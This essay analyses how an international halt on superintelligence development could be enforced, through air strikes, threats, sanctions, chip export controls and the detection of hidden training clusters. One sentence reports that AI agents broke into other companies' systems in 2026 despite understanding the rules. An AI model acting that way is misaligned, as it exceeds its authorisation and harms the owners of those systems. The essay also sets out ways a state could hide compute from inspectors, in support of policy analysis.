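Carlsmith estimated the harm from a one-year delay that nobody has to fight for. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, and he put the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. He reasoned that even if a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought the first few years of safety research would easily achieve that.

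A strike also risks war. Suppose a strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a war and a 30 percent chance of delaying a project by two years, and each year of delay lets researchers reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.6 points, so the catastrophe would have to be more than eight times as bad as the war for the strike to be worthwhile. If the holdout kept rebuilding and the coalition attacked ten times, with the same risk of war each time, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 percent.

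The formula also leaves out AI's possible benefits. If *p* is 10 percent, nine out of ten projects that a coalition destroyed would not have caused a catastrophe, and some might have produced new medicines or great wealth. Matthew Barnett thought these lost benefits would grow the longer a halt lasted, while each extra year of safety research would be worth less than the last.

### Mistakes about the danger

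Governments would have to act on their own estimates of *p*. A government that overestimates the danger may bomb a harmless data center, and the others cannot undo the attack by being more cautious. Under MIRI's draft, any member may act alone. If five governments each had an independent 10 percent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 41 percent. Requiring several governments to agree would prevent some of these attacks, but it would also stop fewer dangerous projects.

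*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. That is a reason to demand strong evidence about the particular project, not just about superintelligence in general.

Matthew Barnett thought in 2023 that the general case for catastrophe was too abstract to justify drastic measures. He pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of human morality, and he expected ordinary commercial pressure to make AIs kind. This argument has looked weaker since AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, because a model can understand the rules and still break them.

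### Threats that nobody believes

Even people who would accept the risk of war may doubt that a threat would work. titotal imagined Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or face air strikes on Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance that Washington would comply below 1 percent. American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They would probably speed up their AI research and move their data centers out of reach. China would then have to back down or start a war. titotal thought a coalition would face the same choice if a nuclear-armed country refused to join its treaty.

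The coalition's own voters might also weaken its threat. Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution paper that the benefits of AI make the political climate unfavorable to sustained restraint. A government that struggles to keep its own companies within the limits will have trouble convincing anyone that it would go to war to enforce those limits. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recommends nuclear arms control as a model for red lines and crisis channels, but finds that Washington and Beijing lack the trust a mutual freeze would need.

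Yudkowsky's comparison with ordinary law in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* offers a reply. He wanted the force behind a halt to be so predictable that governments would rarely have to use it. Many treaties instead rely on members wanting others to comply too, or fearing trade penalties. The police are also far stronger than the people they arrest, whereas a coalition confronting a nuclear power could lose its own cities. But he is right that making a threat has different consequences from carrying it out, and the formula covers only a strike that happens.

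Let *t* be the chance that the builder defies the threat. With the earlier numbers, making the threat and carrying it out if necessary reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10 × (1 − *t*) + 3*t* percentage points, and adds 5*t* points to the chance of war.

- If the builder defies the threat 10 percent of the time, the coalition removes 9.3 points of AI risk and adds 0.5 points of war risk.
- If it defies the threat 99 percent of the time, as in titotal's example, the coalition removes about 3.1 points and adds about 5.

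If the two disasters are equally bad, the threat is worth making as long as the builder defies it less than about 83 percent of the time. But carrying it out would do more harm than good, so a builder that knows this has reason to expect a bluff. A coalition that considers extinction ten times as bad as war doesn't have this problem, because it would rather strike than let the project continue. This is why Yudkowsky wants the great powers to convince everyone that they are more terrified of superintelligence than of using military force. Convincing a nuclear-armed rival of that would be hard, and a country that responds by hiding its data centers lowers *q*.

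### The risk of war without a halt

Leaving a project alone could also lead to war, since frightened rivals may attack it even if there is no treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that America's adversaries might attack even if AI could never give the United States the power they feared.

Suppose that the chance of war is 3 percent if the coalition does nothing and 5 percent if it strikes, and that a strike lowers the risk of an AI disaster by 3 percentage points. The strike then adds only 2 points of war risk, so it is the better choice even if a war and an AI disaster would be equally bad.

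Patell and Guest, however, suggest an alternative to both a strike and doing nothing: the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If other nations believed this, the risk of war would fall. Such a promise would do less to reassure governments that fear American developers will lose control of their AI, since good intentions would not protect anyone from a loss of control.

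### Power that outlasts the danger

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose doubted that governments could establish an effective global pause. She thought that even if they could, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. She also expected countries that paused to be tempted to attack those that did not.

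Matthew Barnett argued that enforcement might become harsher over time. In 2023 a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which he thought might eventually be enough for human-level AI, cost about $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade. Researchers would also keep finding more efficient methods, and preventing that would mean policing what people publish. He concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that creating a world government might mean war with countries that refused to join. He agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was.

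A halt could also last longer than its founders intended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phaseout. Barnett thought the same could happen with AI if developers had to prove their systems safe, since nobody knows how to do that.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay by an adviser on US chip export controls, questions the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Inspectors can track uranium without watching everyone who uses electricity, but AI chips have many legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading everyone's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The essay warns that a government with this much control could lock in its own power and create a future "worse than no future at all." On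 that view, a halt that reduced the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points would make things worse if it increased the risk of such a regime by the same amount.

Yudkowsky replies that people made similar predictions about nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them, but governments slowed their spread for decades without one. He also argues that, for almost everyone, a ban on spending billions of dollars on an illegal data center would add very little to the law. This argument is persuasive while dangerous training costs billions, but less so as training gets cheaper. MIRI's draft already covers clusters that cost about $500,000.

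Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He thinks a large coalition could control chips well enough to prevent disaster for at least a few years, and possibly a fair amount longer. Ruling out secret work on algorithms everywhere in the world would require surveillance that he finds much scarier. The argument about tyranny is therefore much stronger against a halt lasting decades than against one lasting a few years. Because it is mainly about surveillance, it would apply to a long halt even if enforcement never led to an air strike. Carlsmith also points out that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and he suggests sunset clauses and several independent oversight bodies as safeguards.

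A narrower problem is that the power to bomb could be abused. titotal gave the example of Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a disease and then facing threats of war from countries with which it had signed no agreement. MIRI's draft would allow narrow medical AI, but other governments would still decide what counted as narrow. A commenter on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, argued that a treaty authorizing such attacks would set a bad precedent.

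### The effect on milder measures

MacAskill worries that calling for a halt does political damage. In his comment, he described talking to someone who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person equated AI safety with stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big part of the reason. He favors many smaller measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development.

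His story is weak evidence that talk of force causes the damage. It concerns one person, the link to the article is a guess, and the potential donor apparently objected that a halt was unrealistic, not that it was violent. VICE's coverage is better evidence, since its headline was about nuclear war. But the article did not stop people from discussing gentler kinds of enforcement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, supporters and critics who debated a pause later in 2023 pictured enforcing it with ordinary diplomatic pressure and a ban on chip exports to countries that refused.

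Leaving force out can also draw criticism. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had not mentioned it, critics would have said he didn't realize that someone might have to enforce his treaty. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, made a similar complaint about a 2025 public statement against building superintelligence. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign."

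Yudkowsky also has less to lose if milder measures suffer. He told the New York Times that any result short of a treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death," The Decoder reported. One person who replied to MacAskill doubted that his easier measures would bring the risk of takeover below 50 percent. Protecting those measures is a poor reason to keep quiet about enforcement if that is right, but if MacAskill's lower estimates of the risk are right, losing a major donor to AI safety could matter more than anything gained by discussing air strikes frankly.

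## Whether sanctions change what holdout states do

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would try sanctions before force, and critics of force such as titotal would rather cut off trade with a holdout than bomb it. Sanctions might persuade a government to stop banned AI work, deter it from starting, or deny it the chips it needs. They have a poor record of persuading governments to stop, but a better one of deterring them and restricting their supplies.

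### What the case collections found

Much of the research on sanctions starts from a collection of cases that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled. The 1990 edition covered 115 episodes since 1914. The compilers scored each one from 1 to 4 for how far the target met the demands, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, 40 episodes succeeded, about a third.

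In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes using a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of the demands after sanctions began, and there could be no more believable explanation. Only five cases passed, or 4 percent of the 115. Pape attributed 18 of the others to war, military threats or foreign-backed coups. White rule in Rhodesia, for example, ended in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions, but he credited the guerrillas. In eight cases the target had made no real concession, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. He thought sanctions usually fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer and governments can find substitutes or shift the hardship onto their opponents.

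Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) reports that a newer data set gives a success rate of about 30 percent, close to the original figure. Pape's standard is more useful for deciding whether sanctions could replace air strikes, because a case settled by military force is no evidence that sanctions could have settled it alone. It is too strict for judging a coalition that keeps force in reserve and uses sanctions to add pressure.

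Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, extended the collection to 174 cases and looked at when sanctions succeed.

| Feature of the case | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Modest change of policy demanded | 51% |
| Major change of policy or military weakening sought | 30% |
| Cordial relations beforehand | 46% |
| Neutral relations beforehand | 33% |
| Antagonistic relations beforehand | 19% |
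| Democratic target | 47% |
| Autocratic target | 28% |

Force or the threat of it played a part in seven of the nine successes against antagonistic targets. Successful sanctions also cost the target more, an average of 3.3 percent of its national output compared with 1.6 percent for failed ones. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore advise imposing sanctions in full at once instead of tightening them gradually.

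The 1990 edition classified nuclear nonproliferation as a modest demand. A government that expects superintelligence to secure its future would not consider giving it up a modest demand, so the 30 percent row is probably the better guide for AI.

### Programs that never began

These figures leave out governments that gave in before being sanctioned. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that most successes are in this group. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against nuclear programs far more likely. Miller compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that, after this change, those that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security rarely started a program. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, and sanctions seldom persuaded them to stop.

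Suppose 40 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 30 of them. Sanctions then stop one of the ten that go ahead. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10 percent, even though the policy stopped 31 of the 40 governments.

Nicholas Miller's 2018 book found that sanctions stopped only three of 22 bomb programs already under way, as Matthew Fuhrmann noted in a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Fuhrmann added that imposed sanctions can still work when the government did not expect them or when they hurt more than it expected. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began bomb programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

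Pape and Miller disagree about whether US pressure on Taiwan in 1976 to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel worked. Pape counted it as a failure because Taiwan promised to stop and then carried on, while Miller counted it as a success because Taiwan eventually gave up its program. Both descriptions are accurate, but the secret work lasted until 1988, when a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA exposed it. A coalition trying to stop superintelligence could not wait 12 years for a state to keep its promise.

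The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in the 1970s, and the main nuclear exporters began to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Andrew Coe argued in the roundtable that Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to keep nuclear weapons from both countries' allies. This weakens the case that American sanctions were the sole cause, but it is encouraging for a halt that Washington and Beijing enforced together. The dependence that Miller measured also included American troops and military aid. South Korea risked losing its main protector as well as an export market, and a coalition could not threaten every holdout with the loss of military protection.

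A threat of sanctions also fails if restraint brings no reward, as Miller argued in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after 1991, but the sanctions stayed and an invasion followed. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. A government deciding whether to give up its data centers would know this history, and MIRI's ban on using Protective Actions to replace a government would only partly reassure it.

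### North Korea and Iran

North Korea had little trade to cut off. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them after later tests. By the end of 2017, the sanctions banned the country's exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped its fuel imports. North Korea carried out five more tests over that period. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4 percent in 2018, and in February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex in return for relief from the harshest sanctions. Donald Trump refused, and Kim kept both the complex and his weapons.

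Kim had negotiated because he badly wanted sanctions relief, but he could walk away without it. China handles nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade and has never wanted the country to collapse. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea has also found income that customs checks can't stop. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

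An earlier bargain, the 1994 Agreed Framework, had done better. North Korea froze its plutonium program for eight years in return for promises of fuel, reactors and better relations. Miller wrote that the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits, North Korea then began enriching uranium in secret, and the United States abandoned the deal. This case is consistent with Coe's view that generous and believable rewards should work about as well as sanctions.

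The first UN sanctions on Iran, in 2006, had little visible effect, and by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Iran depended on selling oil, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying it and the United States penalized foreign banks that handled payments for it. Together these measures cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions. He reached an interim agreement that November and a full one in 2015, under which Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium.

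Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but the United States had also lowered its demand, from no enrichment to a small program under inspection. A coalition enforcing an AI halt could similarly offer to allow supervised computing, but it could not safely allow even a small superintelligence project.

Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. On August 28, 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany triggered the agreement's "snapback" clause, and UN sanctions returned a month later.

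Russia and China refused to recognize the restored UN sanctions on Iran, and China was already buying most of Iran's exported oil. The sanctions have no expiry date, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution to lift them, so Iran would have reason to doubt any new promise of relief. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned, so nobody can now tell what the sanctions would have achieved on their own.

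Even the successful round of sanctions worked slowly. The interim agreement came seven years after the first UN sanctions and more than a year after the European oil embargo. A holdout with a large data center could pass MIRI's training ceiling within days.

### The Montreal Protocol

Trade measures have brought outsiders into a treaty without the threat of force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stop exporting CFCs to them. They also had to refuse those countries' refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. An outsider could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

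The Montreal Protocol also offered rewards for joining. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for money. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports of refrigerators and cars. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put more pressure on holdouts as more countries joined. Suppose a country gains 1 by continuing to make CFCs, and would lose 4 if it could not sell the affected goods anywhere. It will want to join once members make up more than a quarter of its market. If it gains 5, it will not want to join however many other countries do.

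Countries had little to gain from breaking the CFC ban. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and no government expected CFCs to give it military dominance. A leader who expects superintelligence to do so is in the position of the country that gains 5. Cheating on the CFC ban also did little harm. In 2018 scientists reported unexplained emissions of a banned CFC, which later work traced largely to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down, and the episode delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Under the single-project premise, one superintelligence project that went unnoticed for as long could kill everyone.

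### Export controls on AI chips

Pape's 4 percent figure excludes what he called strategic embargoes, which deny an adversary critical goods to delay its military progress. A chip embargo fits that description, so the figure has no bearing on whether a coalition could keep a holdout short of computing power. The American controls on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, are the closest test.

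Smugglers have evaded chip export controls on a large scale. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and made up perhaps 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, though the share could have been from 1 to 40 percent. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI started with indictments and press reports covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and compared the result with a separate estimate of sales on China's gray market. Its 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling has been detected.

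Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

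Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not or would not tell the Senate in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Megaspeed had become a certified Nvidia cloud provider in 2023 with no customers and almost no money. The American rule of November 16 requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and also restricts rentals, but it is too recent to judge.

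The controls have still left China far behind. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, while the United States has received 72 percent. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States in 2026. Chinese companies have had strong reasons to expand since 2022, so these figures are good evidence that a chip embargo can hold back even a rich industrial country.

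A country that is far behind in the AI race can still greatly exceed the limits set by a halt. One owner running 660,000 H100-equivalents as a single cluster could pass MIRI's training ceiling in about an hour. A coalition enforcing a halt would have some advantages that American officials lack. It would track chips from the factory, and the Chinese authorities would help catch smugglers, whereas selling smuggled chips inside China is legal today. But the coalition would have to let through far fewer smuggled chips than American officials do now.

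### Middle powers, isolated states and great powers

Sanctions are most likely to sway a middle power that depends on trade. Such a country has export markets to lose and imports nearly all its AI chips. All countries other than the United States and China have together received less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Miller's evidence suggests that many of these governments would never begin a forbidden project if they expected automatic penalties and trusted that the penalties would end once they complied. The United States and China would both have to take part, because a country punished by only one could turn to the other. The coalition would also have to act while the country was still acquiring chips.

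An isolated state has little to lose from further sanctions, but it can't make advanced chips. North Korea could mine its own uranium and build the rest of a bomb program over decades, but it would have to buy or steal the hardware for a large training run. An embargo is therefore more promising than it was for nuclear weapons, though not reliable. It would take only 16,000 H100s to exceed MIRI's ceiling on training compute in two days, about one-fortieth of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China. A patron willing to supply that many chips would defeat the embargo, and China and Russia have already weakened the existing sanctions on North Korea.

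Sanctions have hardly been tested against a great power that can retaliate in kind. In the median case that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sanctioning country's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. The American economy is less than twice the size of China's. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply, but China dominates the refining of rare earths, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In October 2025 China announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The United States would find it hard to force China into a halt by economic means, but China's ability to retaliate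 would also give the United States a reason to honor a halt that both had agreed to.

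## Whether secret training facilities could be found

Sanctions and force work only against a project that other governments know about. Whether those governments could find a secret project depends mainly on its size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but a site with 1,000 could pass for an ordinary commercial building and would still be large enough to break MIRI's draft treaty.

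### The size of an illegal training run

Suppose each H100-equivalent performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical speed, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Then:

time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 5 × 10¹⁴)

| Training run | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 4 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 23 days | 1.4 megawatts |
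| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 23 days | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 230 days | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 230 days | 140 megawatts |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for a halt, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in MIRI's draft, to 10²⁷. A builder willing to wait 230 days would need 100,000 chips to reach the highest ceiling but only 100 to reach the lowest.

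A coalition that chose 10²⁴ could not expect to detect every breach, though an undetected one might still be far from dangerous.

### Chip sales records

Inspectors could follow new AI chips from the factory, but chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Working from this count, Koopmanschap and Barten thought further research could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treated that figure as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because no single owner is likely to hold all of those chips, but a thousandth of them would be enough for the 23-day run.

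Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, are much more hopeful, saying that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Both figures could be right, because owners can declare many chips that outsiders can't find.

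Under MIRI's draft, members would have 120 days to locate their clusters and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A government running a secret project could falsify its register, so others would compare it with sales records, but smugglers falsify those too. CNAS described sellers who used foreign shell companies and labeled their shipments as tea or toys. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee cited interviews with eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS reported one order at $50,000 per chip. At that price, $100 million buys 2,000 H100s, which could pass MIRI's ceiling in 12 days.

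Large purchases leave traces. Bloomberg discovered plans for 39 data centers in western China with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* noted that none of Bloomberg's sources familiar with American investigations had known about the project. China's armed forces have also published thousands of AI-related procurement documents, which ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used to show that they were acquiring advanced American chips. But these buyers were not trying very hard to hide, and a government breaking a treaty would stop publishing such documents.

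The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a joint American and Chinese system for controlling AI, has made the most detailed public estimate of what could stay hidden. The group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

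The group's median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its scenario begins when the world has many more chips than now. That many chips could complete a 10²⁷ run in about 15 days. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone would discover the project later. The group also thought such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That conclusion applies to the group's plan, in which legal AI keeps improving under supervision and the hidden project falls further behind. Under a halt, legal AI would stop improving, so a small secret project could overtake it.

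### Satellite images and power use

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company documents, and estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. TechSpot reported that these estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

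Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of satellite detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

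The main test behind that limit is small. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have better images than the public does and might find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are uncertain about clusters of 1,000, and say the search may become quite difficult below 100.

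These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. A builder could put a cluster inside a factory that already has cooling towers, and Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that active concealment might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Infrared images could reveal the cluster's waste heat, but a working factory gives off heat too.

Electricity records can reveal a large load without showing what it powers. A training cluster runs day and night at a nearly constant load, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run constantly. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A utility would notice a load of 10 megawatts, but a customer drawing 100 kilowatts would be one among millions of similar customers. Foreign governments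 would also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating state could refuse or fake.

A large project could avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Few countries can build such a reactor, so mostly great powers could do this.

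### Underground, underwater and scattered sites

Burying a data center does not hide the heat it gives off. Removing 140 megawatts of heat with river water, if the water warms by 10°C, would take about 3.3 cubic meters of water per second, while a 1.4-megawatt site would need only 33 liters per second. The excavation is visible from above, but analysts may not be able to tell it from a mine or a tunnel.

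Seawater could cool a hidden data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Heat would probably give it away only in very shallow or calm water, but its builders would have trouble hiding the construction, and ships would have to visit for repairs. States could also agree to place small underwater microphones and drones in likely areas. An underground site is much easier to maintain, and its construction is easier to disguise, so it is a more plausible choice for a government that wants to cheat.

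A builder could also split the work among many small clusters connected through the internet. Ordinary training moves huge amounts of data between chips, but newer methods move much less. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described a Google DeepMind method that trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with little loss of quality. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/500 of MIRI's ceiling. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect had already trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

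MIRI's researchers found that their draft had been too lenient, because an evader could gather thousands of chips in groups just below the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They added a second limit, on the chips' fast memory. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep that secret.

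MIRI is probably right about frontier-scale training, but a training run at the draft's limit would be much harder to spot. A thousand H100s in groups of 16 would fill only 63 sites. Satellites and inspectors would be nearly useless for finding such a network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still work.

### Intercepted messages, whistleblowers and missing researchers

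A training cluster can run without an internet connection, so eavesdroppers are more likely to overhear the people around it ordering parts, booking travel or talking to colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how small a project intelligence agencies could find this way, because a careful builder can suppress such signals.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each employee independently had a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 39 percent for a staff of 100 and 99 percent for a staff of 1,000. But employees are not independent, since the same fear or patriotism can silence them all. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s on, and the West learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in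 1989. A state with harsh secret police could hide a much smaller AI project for longer than these percentages imply.

A sudden lack of publications can also point to secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. AI researchers who vanish from conferences might attract similar attention, but a gap in someone's publications would mean little under a halt, because banned research would disappear from journals everywhere.

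MIRI's draft therefore relies on monitoring people's jobs. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview them, check where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Officials could keep track of that many people, but a secret project might need only a few dozen of them, and fewer if AI systems did much of the research.

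### Challenge inspections

Inspectors eventually have to look inside a suspicious building. The draft treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year per country, with access within 24 hours. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one, including on its own territory.

Twenty inspections are useful only if intelligence has already narrowed the search. If a country had 500 buildings that might hide a cluster of 1,000 chips, 20 random inspections would have a 4 percent chance of finding it. If intelligence had cut the list to 40 buildings, the chance would be 50 percent.

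The 24-hour deadline is short compared with a 23-day run, but it is long enough to clear out a small site. A thousand H100s fill about 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes in total, which a truck could remove overnight. Evidence of nuclear work is harder to remove. Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before it let inspectors take samples in 2003, and they still found particles of enriched uranium. Chips leave no such residue, though the heavy wiring and cooling equipment would be harder to explain.

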